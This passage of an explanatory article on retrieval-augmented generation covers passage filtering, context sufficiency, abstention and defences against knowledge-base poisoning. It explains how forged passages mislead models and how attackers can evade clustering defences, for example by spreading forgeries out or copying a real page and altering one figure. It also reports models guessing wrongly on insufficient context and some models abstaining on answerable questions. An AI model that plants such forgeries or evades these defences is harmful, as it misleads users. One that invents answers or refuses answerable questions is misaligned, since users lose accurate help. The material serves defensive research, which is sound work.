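Suppose the shop accepts losing 10% of relevant passages. It takes 99 past questions, finds one relevant passage for each and calculates the cosine between each question and its passage. The ten lowest are 0.41, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.63, 0.64 and 0.66. The cut-off is the tenth-lowest score, so the system keeps every passage that scores at least 0.66.

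Suppose a customer asks a new question, and a new relevant passage receives a score. The method assumes that this score and the 99 calibration scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score has a 1 in 100 chance of holding each rank, from lowest to highest.

The filter drops the new passage only if it scores below the tenth-lowest calibration score. In that case, at most nine calibration scores are lower, so the new score is among the ten lowest of the 100. The chance of this is 10/100, so the filter keeps the passage with 90% probability. Ties can only raise this probability, because the filter keeps passages that score exactly 0.66.

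For n calibration scores and a permitted loss of α, the general rule is

cut-off = the score in place ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, counting from the lowest

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With a permitted loss of 5%, the shop would use the fifth-lowest of its 99 scores. With only eight calibration passages and a loss of 10%, the formula gives 0.9, which rounds down to place 0. No score is low enough, so the filter has to keep everything.

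Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on NeuCLIR and a second collection, RAGTIME. They divided documents into snippets of about 500 characters and scored them both by cosine similarity and by asking GPT-4o for a rating from 0 to 1. Another language model, Llama 3.3, labeled the snippets as relevant or not, and the researchers reviewed a tenth of its labels. They used different topics for calibration and testing.

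When the permitted loss of relevant snippets was between 5% and 40%, both versions kept at least the intended share. With GPT-4o, the share kept often stayed at about 85–87% even when the target was lower, because the model gave many snippets the same rating, so the threshold could move only in large steps.

The table shows how much text the filter removed on NeuCLIR and how good the answers were, measured by ARGUE F1. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on comparing each answer with facts that people had listed. Without filtering, it was 0.69.

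| Permitted loss | Text removed, cosine | Quality, cosine | Text removed, GPT-4o | Quality, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.2% | 0.72 | 46.5% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% | 0.68 |

Chakraborty and colleagues say that filtering reduces the text two- to threefold. That fits the GPT-4o version, which removed 46–70% of the text across the two collections. The cosine version needed a permitted loss of about 20% to halve the text. Answer quality improved slightly but statistically significantly at permitted losses of 5% and 10%, and did not differ significantly from no filtering at 20%. The researchers could not measure answer quality on RAGTIME because it had no lists of facts yet.

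The guarantee covers only the share of relevant passages the filter keeps on average, not how many irrelevant ones it removes. If the scores were random, the filter would still keep about 90% of relevant passages, but also about 90% of irrelevant ones. How much irrelevant text it removes depends on how well the scores separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

Losses can also be uneven across topics. Suppose 90% of the relevant passages concern returns and 10% concern warranties. A filter that keeps 95% of the returns passages but only 45% of the warranty passages still keeps 90% overall. Any fixed cut-off can have this problem, including the cosine version, which uses one cut-off for all questions. If a question needs two passages, each with a 10% chance of being lost, the chance of keeping both could be as low as 80%.

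The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 independent scores, the share that a particular cut-off keeps in the long run has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an unlucky shop might keep 86%. Using more calibration passages reduces this variation.

The calibration cases also have to resemble future ones. If the shop collected its 99 questions in summer and customers ask mostly about gift receipts in January, the filter may lose far more than 10%. Changing the embedding model makes the old cut-off meaningless. The filter also can't recover a relevant passage that the search never found. If a language model supplies the labels, the guarantee covers only passages that the model labelled relevant.

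### Labelling sufficiency

A filter that keeps every relevant passage may still leave the model without enough information to answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "404 Page Not Found" error its name. A text that explains what a 404 error is and what causes it is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory, CERN.

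To test whether a program can recognise such cases, Joren and colleagues had people label whether the context was sufficient to answer each of 115 questions. They deliberately included hard cases, such as contexts that mention a name from the question but don't answer it. They then instructed Gemini 1.5 Pro to break each question into steps, including any hidden assumptions or arithmetic, work through them, and judge whether the context was sufficient. With one worked example in the prompt, the model agreed with the human label on 107 of the 115 questions (93%).

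A smaller model, FLAMe, reached 88%. FLAMe can read only a limited amount of text, so Joren and colleagues split long contexts into 1,600-token pieces and counted a context as sufficient if any piece was. This method would fail in the sale-item example if the two pages ended up in different pieces, because neither piece would contain the whole answer.

### Wrong answers when something is missing

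An ideal model would answer when it has enough information and otherwise say that it doesn't know. Joren and colleagues tested five models on the 115 human-labelled cases, of which 52 had insufficient context. The table shows what the models did in those 52 cases.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 54% | 37% |
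| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 73% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10% | 56% | 35% |

Each case changes a figure by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The models also answered wrongly in 3–25% of the other 63 cases, where the context was sufficient.

Those models date from 2024. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 newer ones with questions about the computer game *Minecraft*. The retrieval corpus contained the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025, and 300 of the 1,000 questions concerned features the wiki documented only after that date. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The retrieved pages covered leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, so they were relevant but insufficient.

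The models admitted they lacked the answer to 17.1% of these 300 questions without retrieval and 56.4% with it. Some said copper horse armour did not exist, which Thakur and colleagues count as a failure because the model couldn't know that. An assistant makes the same mistake if it tells a customer that the shop has no loyalty scheme just because the retrieved pages don't mention one. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at admitting they lacked an answer, although larger models answered more of the other questions correctly.

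Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. This conflicts less than it seems to with the findings of Thakur and colleagues, who counted only questions that the corpus could not answer. Joren and colleagues counted all questions, including those that retrieval made answerable.

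But retrieval can encourage guessing. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The 66.1% covers only questions for which retrieval had failed, and these may have been harder.

### Answering selectively and searching again

An operator could make the assistant refuse whenever the sufficiency check fails, but this would also block good answers. In larger tests by Joren and colleagues, the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Sometimes a model had learned the missing fact in training, and sometimes it guessed correctly between two options.

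Joren and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to predict wrong answers from both the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. The assistant abstains when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. The operator can adjust this threshold to trade coverage, the share of questions answered, against selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. If an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 56 right, its coverage is 70% and its selective accuracy is 80%.

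Adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by 2–10% compared with using the model's confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma at the strictest settings and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, another set of questions that need several facts, the label made no difference for Gemma, which answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly overall.

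Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain from questions it could answer. Thakur and colleagues found that one small model, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36% for the model it was based on. But it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. General-purpose models can abstain too often as well. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained in 26% of cases where it had enough information, and a large Qwen3 model did so in 12%.

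A system can also search again when the retrieved passages are missing something. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a RAG product that does this, which Google released in preview in June 2026. A language model compares the question with the retrieved text and a draft answer, and lists what is missing. If a doctor asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergies but the retrieved records cover only medicines and diet, the system searches again for terms such as "rashes". It answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly when it also had to choose the right collection from four.

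Google gives no figure for questions that none of the collections can answer, and further searching may make results on those questions worse. When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, a model first responded that it had no information about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after another search it answered from a page about a different creature, the Magma Cube. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra text from that of the prompt, which instructed models to judge only whether the context was sufficient, not whether to answer at all. Google's method is more elaborate, so it may not have the same weakness, but an operator should include unanswerable questions when testing it.

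A yes-or-no label also fits poorly when the passages cover only part of a question. If a customer asks how long they have to return an item and who pays the postage, page B may answer only the question about postage. The best reply would give that answer and say that the return period is missing. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on such questions and describes another benchmark that grades evidence at five levels instead of two.

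### A forged page that answers the question

Passage C, the forged policy, passes every test so far. Its cosine of 0.95 is well above the conformal cut-off of 0.66. A cross-encoder or a language model would rate it as a direct answer to the question, Corrective RAG would use it, and it also counts as sufficient.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested this kind of case with three small models. Each question came with five passages. In one condition, none contained the answer. In another, Setiawan replaced the right answer in one passage with a false one, and the other four passages did not answer the question. Setiawan prompted the models to abstain if the context was insufficient.

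The models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when the false passage was present. Most of these answers repeated the planted falsehood. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient reduced the rate only to 37.8%, since the context did contain an answer, though a false one.

Setiawan also had the models answer each question from memory, without any passages, and abstain if this answer differed from the one based on the passages. The rate fell to 13.3%. But when all five passages were good, the models answered only 33% of the questions, down from 79%. The check also needs a confident answer from memory. A model that has never seen the shop's policy has none, so the check would accept C's 90 days.

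## When retrieved passages resemble each other too much

Passage C, the forged policy, passes every test of relevance and sufficiency. But attackers often plant several passages for one question, so that most of the passages the model reads are false. These passages must all match the same question and give the same false answer, and attackers often have a language model write them from a single prompt. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) notes that such texts often share phrasing or a template, so their vectors form a tight cluster. Passages are suspiciously similar if their vectors are much closer together than those of separately written passages about the same question usually are.

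Passages can also be close for two harmless reasons. One is duplication, for example when the shop publishes its returns policy at two web addresses. A program can delete one copy without losing information. The other is that the passages agree on a correct fact. The policy page, the FAQ and the delivery leaflet may all give 30 days because that is the right figure. The distance between vectors doesn't show which explanation applies.

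Poisoned passages tend to be unusually similar to each other. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 between poisoned passages on MS MARCO and 0.309 between good ones. However, they paired each question with one page that answered it and several that were only loosely related, so their good passages were unlikely to resemble each other.

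Jiao and colleagues found a smaller difference among passages that a search had retrieved. On Natural Questions, poisoned passages were an average distance of 0.38 from each other, and good passages were 0.68 from each other (cosines of about 0.93 and 0.77). Across three attacks and three question sets, the poisoned passages were still closer to each other than to the good ones for 896 of 900 questions.

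### TrustRAG and RAGDefender

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence whose first stage divides the retrieved passages into two groups with k-means. K-means assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It produces two groups even if every passage is genuine, so the first stage also measures how much wording the passages in a group share. It uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, and keeps groups with little shared wording.

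Adding this second test, which checks wording, raised the share of passages the first stage kept from 53% to 85% on Natural Questions with no poisoned passages present. On MS MARCO, the first stage kept only 71% even with the test.

The table shows attack success rates for GPT-4o on Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages per question.

| Poisoned passages planted | No defence | TrustRAG's first stage |
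|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 6% |
| 4 | 69% | 15% |
| 3 | 60% | 3% |
| 2 | 49% | 3% |
| 1 | 39% | 35% |

The first stage had almost no effect on a single poisoned passage, because there was no other poisoned passage for it to resemble. Zhou and colleagues intended such cases for a second stage, in which the language model compares the passages with its own knowledge.

Other researchers have found that the first stage removes too many good passages. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* reports a high false-positive rate on all three of its question sets. Kumar and Sahaym found rates of 1% for medical questions, 15% for general and legal ones, and 67% for financial ones. Financial reports repeat a lot of standard wording, which may explain their high rate. They also found that the miss rate varied greatly with how the poisoned passages were written.

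RAGDefender, the method of Kim and colleagues, first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned and then decides which ones they are. For questions that a single passage can answer, it makes the estimate in three steps:

1. It divides the passages into two clusters by merging the closest ones.
2. It finds the five most important words in the retrieved set and counts the passages that contain more than half of them.
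3. If at most half of the passages do, it takes the size of the smaller cluster as the number of poisoned passages. Otherwise it takes the size of the larger one.

For questions that need several passages, RAGDefender uses a different estimate, counting the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the level for the whole set.

If the estimate is four, the method lists the six most similar pairs of passages, since four passages form six pairs. It gives each passage points for every pair it appears in, with more points for more similar pairs, and removes the four passages with the most points. On Natural Questions with six times as many poisoned passages as good ones, average attack success was 34% with the first stage alone, 52% with the second alone and 5% with both.

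For single-passage questions, RAGDefender's estimate of the number of malicious passages is never zero, because each of its two clusters contains at least one passage. It therefore removes at least one passage even from a clean set. This did little harm in the tests by Kim and colleagues, where accuracy on Natural Questions without an attack fell by 2% for Gemini and not at all for the other models. But each question had only one page that answered it, so the tests hardly covered cases where legitimate passages agree with each other.

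Kumar and Sahaym also ran the published code of both filters on PoisonedRAG's own passages for Natural Questions. With ten retrieved passages, TrustRAG's first stage removed over 99% of the poisoned passages and 12% of the good ones, while RAGDefender removed 88% of the poisoned passages and 5% of the good ones. With only five retrieved passages, their figures imply that about 4.8 were poisoned on average, so even a perfect filter would have left the model almost nothing to read.

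### How GuardRAG chooses a group

GuardRAG, the method of Jiao and colleagues, retrieves ten passages instead of five, so that some good ones are more likely to remain after filtering. It then removes near-duplicates. If two passages have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, it keeps only the one that ranks higher for the question.

Next, the method sets the clustering distance τ, which is how close passages must be to count as a group. It measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and sets τ to the middle of the largest gap between two consecutive values. This gap should separate the poisoned passages from most of the good ones, because poisoned passages should have closer neighbours. If τ is above 0.702, the method forms no groups.

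Otherwise, each passage starts as its own group. The program repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members, and stops when that distance exceeds τ. It then scores every group of three or more passages:

S = cos(q, μ) × ln(n + 1) / σ

Here q is the question's vector, μ is the centre of the group, n is the number of passages in it, and σ is their average distance from the centre. A group scores high if it is relevant, large and compact. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score and gives the remaining passages to the model.

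Suppose a customer asks about the return period and the shop's search returns ten passages. One is a second copy of the returns policy, which the method deletes as a near-duplicate. The other nine have these invented distances:

| Passages | Distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|
| Three forged announcements (90 days) | 0.30 each |
| Three pages on return postage | 0.45 each |
| Returns policy (30 days) | 0.70 |
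| Page on gift cards | 0.80 |
| Page on opening hours | 0.85 |

The forged announcements are all 0.30 from each other, the postage pages are all 0.45 from each other, and every other distance is at least 0.70. The gaps in the sorted list are 0.15, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The largest gap is between 0.45 and 0.70, so τ = (0.45 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.575. The program therefore puts the three announcements in one group and the three postage pages in another, and leaves the other passages on their own.

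Three points that are all a distance d apart lie d/√3 from their centre, so σ is 0.173 for the announcements and 0.260 for the postage pages. If the centres have cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 with the question, the scores are

announcements: 0.90 × ln 4 / 0.173 ≈ 7.2

postage pages: 0.80 × ln 4 / 0.260 ≈ 4.3

GuardRAG removes the announcements, so the model reads the 30 days stated in the real policy. The score only ranks the groups, and a group needs no minimum score to be removed. Without the announcements, the postage pages would have been the only group of three, and the method would have removed them.

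Jiao and colleagues give a real example with the same pattern. Five forged passages stated that a football federation had voted the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel "World's Best Defender" in 1992. The forgeries had nearest-neighbour distances of 0.32–0.36, while the other five passages had distances of 0.61–0.95. This put τ at 0.486, and the method removed exactly the five forgeries.

The near-duplicate step can delete the wrong page. An attacker could copy the shop's policy page and change only the number 30 to 90. The two pages could easily have a cosine above 0.98, since documents with different values for the same drug measurement had cosines above 0.97 in the test described earlier. If the forgery ranks higher, GuardRAG deletes the real policy as its duplicate.

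### Results with three and five poisoned passages

Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on 100 questions from each of three sets, with five poisoned passages per question. They used six language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two versions of Llama 2. The table shows average attack success across the six models.

| Attack | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
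| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 4.0% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 6.0% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| POISONCRAFT | 2.2% | 4.5% | 2.7% |

PoisonedRAG has a black-box version, which doesn't use the retriever's internal details, and a white-box version, in which the attacker adjusts the passages' wording to score higher with that retriever. These adjustments also spread the passages out. On MS MARCO, the average distance between them rose from 0.38 to 0.52, and the share that GuardRAG removed fell from 95% to 87%. POISONCRAFT, another published attack, builds its passages from a fixed template, and they were only 0.22–0.26 apart.

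Jiao and colleagues used string matching, so the rates may be somewhat too high. Under the POISONCRAFT attack on Natural Questions, 99% of GPT-5's replies contained the right answer and 13% contained the attacker's, so at least 12% contained both.

The researchers ran parts of the method separately to find out which stage makes it effective, using HotpotQA, Llama-2-13B and three poisoned passages per question.

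| Method | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five passages, no filter | 76% | 22% |
| Ten passages, no filter | 74% | 26% |
| Five passages, clustering and removal | 8% | 60% |
| Ten passages, full method | 3% | 86% |

Clustering and removal stopped most of the attacks. Retrieving more passages had little effect by itself, but with the filter it raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 86%, because more good passages remained.

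Setting the distance τ separately for each question also helped. On MS MARCO with five poisoned passages, a fixed distance of 0.4 caught 18% of them and removed 7% of the good passages. A fixed distance of 0.6 caught 83% but removed 24% of the good ones. Setting it for each question caught 95% and removed 10%.

Jiao and colleagues also compared GuardRAG with RobustRAG, which combines answers based on separate passages, and ReliabilityRAG, which looks for a set of passages that don't contradict each other. Each defence received the same ten passages, five of them poisoned. The table shows GPT-4o's results, with attack success first and the share of correct answers second.

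| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 73% | 40% / 63% | 23% / 70% |
| RobustRAG | 33% / 67% | 30% / 70% | 37% / 64% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 46% / 54% | 37% / 65% | 40% / 60% |
| GuardRAG | 8% / 84% | 0% / 86% | 2% / 88% |

On two of the three sets, GPT-4o did better with no defence than with either of the older methods, partly because half the passages were poisoned. This is especially hard for methods that rely on good passages outnumbering bad ones. With three poisoned passages, ReliabilityRAG reduced attack success from 32% to 16% on HotpotQA and from 22% to 14% on Natural Questions, although GuardRAG still did better, at 6% and 0%. The older methods also helped the weaker Llama-2-13B in every test with five poisoned passages. The comparison doesn't include TrustRAG or RAGDefender, which work most like GuardRAG, so it can't show whether GuardRAG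 groups passages better than they do.

GuardRAG took an average of 7.7 seconds per question, compared with 12.0 for RobustRAG and 11.3 for ReliabilityRAG. Its filter does not call a language model.

### One forged passage or a scattered group

GuardRAG ignores groups of fewer than three passages, so an attacker can avoid it by planting only one or two. Planting so few weakens the attack but often doesn't stop it. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that one planted passage made GPT-5.5 give the false answer to 30–46% of questions. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak to detect when the search retrieves only a few poisoned passages.

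TrustRAG's second stage is meant to cover this case. In the one-passage test described earlier, Dahal and Xiong found a benefit from the full TrustRAG only when a language model judged the replies. With five poisoned passages on HotpotQA, string matching also showed a benefit, with attack success falling from 96% to 32%.

A filter that removes groups of very similar passages can even help a lone forgery. Suppose the three closest passages in the shop example are the policy page, the FAQ and the delivery leaflet, which all give 30 days, and the passage at 0.70 is a forged announcement of 90 days. The distances and scores are the same as before, so GuardRAG removes the three correct passages and keeps the forgery.

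An attacker who wants to plant more passages can try to make them less alike. Jiao and colleagues first split five poisoned passages into two differently written groups, one of three and one of two. GuardRAG still removed 99% of them and kept attack success at 6%, compared with 76% without a defence. Removing only the group of three would have caught 60%, so the two groups must usually have been close enough to merge. The test is therefore weak evidence of how GuardRAG handles groups that are far apart.

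The second attack was harder to stop. The attacker generated 15 candidate passages for each question and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that were spread out but still ranked high. GuardRAG removed 72% of the poisoned passages, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without a defence. The model answered 64% of the questions correctly. Because the passages were spread out, at least three of them reached the top ten for 93% of the questions instead of 100%.

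Kim and colleagues tried similar attacks on RAGDefender. When the attacker made the poisoned passages as dissimilar as possible, the attack succeeded 15% of the time on MS MARCO, compared with 97% without a defence. In another test, the attacker planted ten times as many poisoned passages as good ones, in several groups that each gave a different false answer. This attack succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 99% without a defence. Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

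### Facts that many pages repeat

Jiao and colleagues also tested GuardRAG without an attack. They used the original corpus, a version with near-identical copies of correct passages, and a version with paraphrases of those passages.

| Corpus | Correct answers | Good passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 11.4% |
| With copies | 90% | 27.2% |
| With paraphrases | 72% | 35.6% |

The copies did no harm because the near-duplicate step deleted most of them and kept one of each. The paraphrases were different enough to pass that step but similar enough to form a group, so GuardRAG removed an average of 3.6 good passages per question.

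Even on the original corpus, the filter removed a larger share of good passages than the 3% measured during the black-box attack on HotpotQA. It removes at most one group of passages per question. During an attack, that is usually the forged group, but when there is no attack, it can only be a group of good passages. An operator who measures false positives only during attacks would therefore underestimate how many good passages the filter removes the rest of the time.

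The upper limit on τ is supposed to prevent this. Jiao and colleagues set it at 0.702, which is 80% of the average distance between good passages in a separate sample (0.877). But in their attack tests, good passages were on average only 0.65–0.68 apart, so the limit was too high to keep many of them separate.

In one example, the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five forged passages gave Montgomery County, and four good ones supported the right answer, Lehigh County. The largest gap put τ at 0.697, just under the limit, and all nine passages merged into one group. GuardRAG removed all nine and left the model with a page of apartment listings. The model still answered correctly, presumably because it had learned the fact in training, but a model would not have learned a shop's return period that way.

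GuardRAG can lose the answers to the questions that the corpus covers best, because it removes large, compact groups of relevant passages. A single page can't form such a group, but the more good pages there are that state the same fact, the more likely they are to form one. For example, a shop may repeat an important fact in its policy, FAQ, delivery leaflet and order confirmations, often in similar words. The same happens when many sites summarise one piece of medical advice or reprint a press release.

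The shop can reduce this risk by using hashes to exempt pages it has approved, as it did for the glossary. For pages from outside sources, which this doesn't help with, the operator could keep only the highest-ranked passage from each suspicious group. A well-documented fact would still reach the model, but so would one passage from each forged group, and the model would have to choose between them.

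## Whether passages confirm or contradict each other

GuardRAG, the filter by Jiao and colleagues, removes passages that are too similar to each other. Other defences rely on the opposite assumption, that a claim is more likely to be true if several passages support it. Agreement is good evidence only if most of the passages that answer the question were written honestly, each contains the answer by itself, and their writers found it independently.

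Independence matters even without an attacker. Suppose five writers independently look up the shop's return period, and each has an 80% chance of getting it right. The chance that at least three are right is 94%. If four of them instead copy the fifth, all five pages are right or wrong together, and that chance falls to 80%.

Suppose the assistant retrieves five passages, and an attacker's pages, which give 90 days, displace the lowest-ranked legitimate ones. The table shows how many passages give 30 days and how many give 90.

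| Forged pages | All honest pages state the period | Only two honest pages state it | One vote per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–1 | 2–1 | 1–1 |
| 2 | 3–2 | 2–2 | 1–1 |
| 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1–1 |

The right answer survives two forged pages if every honest page states the period, but only one if just two of them state it. The last column is always a tie because the shop's pages all repeat one policy and the forgeries all come from one attacker, so each side counts as one source. Counting can't break the tie, so the operator has to decide which source to trust.

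The middle column is probably the most realistic. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) collected Google results for three sets of questions and found that only 19–31% of the passages contained the right answer word for word. At that rate, a list of ten would contain two or three such passages, which three coordinated forgeries could match or outnumber.

### One answer from each passage

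When a model reads all the passages together, one bad passage can affect how it uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG to prevent this. The model answers the question once for each passage, with only that passage in the prompt, and responds "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

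For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. Free text is harder, because "30 days" and "You have 30 days from delivery" are different strings with the same meaning. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those whose count reaches a threshold:

threshold = min(0.2 × n, 3)

Here n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and 0.2 and 3 are the settings Xiang and colleagues used for short answers. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

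If ten passages answer and the one that says "90 days" is forged, the threshold is 2, so RobustRAG drops "90 days" because it appears in only one answer. With five answers, the threshold is 1, and RobustRAG keeps both "90 days" and "30 days". The model receives the keywords in alphabetical order without their counts, so its input doesn't show that four passages support "30 days" and only one supports "90 days". An operator who retrieves only five passages would need a higher threshold to exclude the forged figure.

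A second version of RobustRAG combines the answers while the model is writing. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns when reading each passage separately. No passage can add more than 1 to a token's total, so a few forgeries have limited influence. This version loses less information in long answers.

### How many forgeries a vote can tolerate

The multiple-choice vote shows why separate answers allow a guarantee. Suppose the attacker adds b forged passages. Among the good passages that remain in the list, W vote for the leading answer and R for the runner-up. The forgeries can't change these votes, because the model answered from each passage separately. They can only add up to b votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

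W − R > b

If all the good passages in a list of k give the same answer, then W = k − b and R = 0. The condition becomes k − b > b, or b < k/2, so the vote tolerates two forgeries among five passages and four among ten. If only two good passages answer, it tolerates only one forgery. These limits match the table of votes for the shop.

For keywords, a program has to consider more possibilities. With a threshold of 2 and one forgery, a keyword that appears in two good answers always survives, and one that appears in no good answer never does. The attacker can decide whether a keyword that appears in exactly one good answer survives. The program runs the model on every combination of these uncertain keywords and certifies the question only if every resulting answer is right. If there are more than 15 uncertain keywords, it skips this check and treats the question as uncertified.

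A certificate holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. But it covers only one question with one set of good passages and a fixed number of forgeries. Computing it also requires the right answer, so an operator can certify test questions but not a new question from a customer.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method with ten passages. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, using the vote for multiple-choice questions and the keyword version for the rest. The first two columns of figures show results without an attack, and the last shows the certified result for one forged passage.

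| Task | No defence | RobustRAG | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| News questions, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 72 | 62 | 46 |

The model may still answer an uncertified question correctly when attacked. Under the PoisonedRAG attack with one forged passage, it answered 64% of the short news questions and 55% of Natural Questions correctly. With five forged passages among ten, the certified share fell to zero, as the formula predicts.

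RobustRAG lost more accuracy in later tests than in the table, which suggests only a small loss on short answers. When Wei and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and five clean passages, the share of correct answers fell from 82% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 91% to 80% on MS MARCO and from 81% to 43% on HotpotQA, where questions often need facts from more than one page. The shorter list of passages may explain part of the loss, and a stronger model also has more accuracy to lose when it can't read the passages together.

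### The largest consistent set

ReliabilityRAG, the method of Shen and colleagues, also begins by generating a separate answer from each passage. It discards passages that lead to "I don't know". A small language model trained to recognise contradictions then compares every pair of remaining answers. ReliabilityRAG looks for the largest set of passages in which no two answers contradict each other, and gives the full text of those passages to the main language model.

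Suppose the shop's assistant retrieves these five passages, in order of rank:

| Rank | Passage | Answer from that passage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy page | 30 days |
| 2 | FAQ | 30 days |
| 3 | Delivery leaflet | 30 days for every customer |
| 4 | Forged announcement | 90 days |
| 5 | Forged members' page | 30 days, or 90 for members |

Passage 4 contradicts passages 1, 2 and 3. Passage 5 contradicts only passage 3, because a plain "30 days" doesn't rule out a longer period for members. A set with no contradictions can therefore have at most two passages if it includes passage 4. Without passage 4, the only contradiction left is between 3 and 5, so the largest sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. ReliabilityRAG breaks the tie by rank. Passage 3 ranks above 5, so it chooses {1, 2, 3} and removes both forgeries.

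A computer can check every set in this way for up to about 20 passages, which have roughly a million subsets.

If contradiction detection were perfect, ReliabilityRAG would keep exactly the good passages whenever they were in the majority. The good passages would all be consistent with each other, and any consistent set containing a forgery would have to leave all of them out, so it would be smaller. Shen and colleagues also simulated a detector that wrongly flags 5% of pairs of good passages and misses 20% or 40% of the contradictions between good and forged ones. Forgeries almost never entered the largest consistent set until there were more than about three among ten passages, or seven among twenty.

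The simulation treats errors as random, but an attacker can cause them deliberately. If the delivery leaflet had said only "30 days", nothing would contradict the members' page, and the largest set would be {1, 2, 3, 5}. Shen and colleagues tested this kind of attack with forged passages that led to the answer "A or B", where A is right and B is false. When the forgery ranked first among fifty passages, it entered the chosen set for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose the answer A, which the other passages gave on its own. A customer who reads that members have 90 days might still believe it.

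The next table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on RealtimeQA (a set of news questions) and Natural Questions when given ten passages. Each cell lists accuracy without an attack, with one false passage ranked first, and with one false passage ranked tenth, in that order.

| Method | News questions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% / 45% / 55% | 67% / 59% / 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% / 67% / 68% | 60% / 58% / 59% |
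| ReliabilityRAG | 76% / 70% / 76% | 66% / 64% / 66% |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduced accuracy on clean lists. On biographies, it scored 80 out of 100, compared with 61 for RobustRAG's keyword version and 81 with no defence. The model still reads whole passages, so it loses less detail than it would with a list of keywords.

For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random pairs of passages, favouring higher-ranked ones, and has the model answer from each pair. It then looks for the largest set of answers that are consistent with each other. If forged passages hold 10% of the sampling weight, the probability that a pair contains no forged passage is 0.9² = 0.81. Shen and colleagues calculate that, in this case, there is at least a 97.9% chance that most of the pairs contain none.

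In the test, though, a malicious passage that ranked first of fifty entered the chosen set for 61% of the questions, even though it had only about 10% of the weight. Many of the other passages were irrelevant and dropped out, which left few legitimate passages to compete with it. The same passage entered the set for 12% of questions when it ranked 25th and for 0.8% when it ranked 50th.

The method is therefore only as reliable as the ranking. Shen and colleagues assume a web search engine whose developers have worked against manipulation for two decades. The shop's vector search has had no such work, and it ranked the forged policy above the real one. An operator could instead rank passages by how much it trusts their sources.

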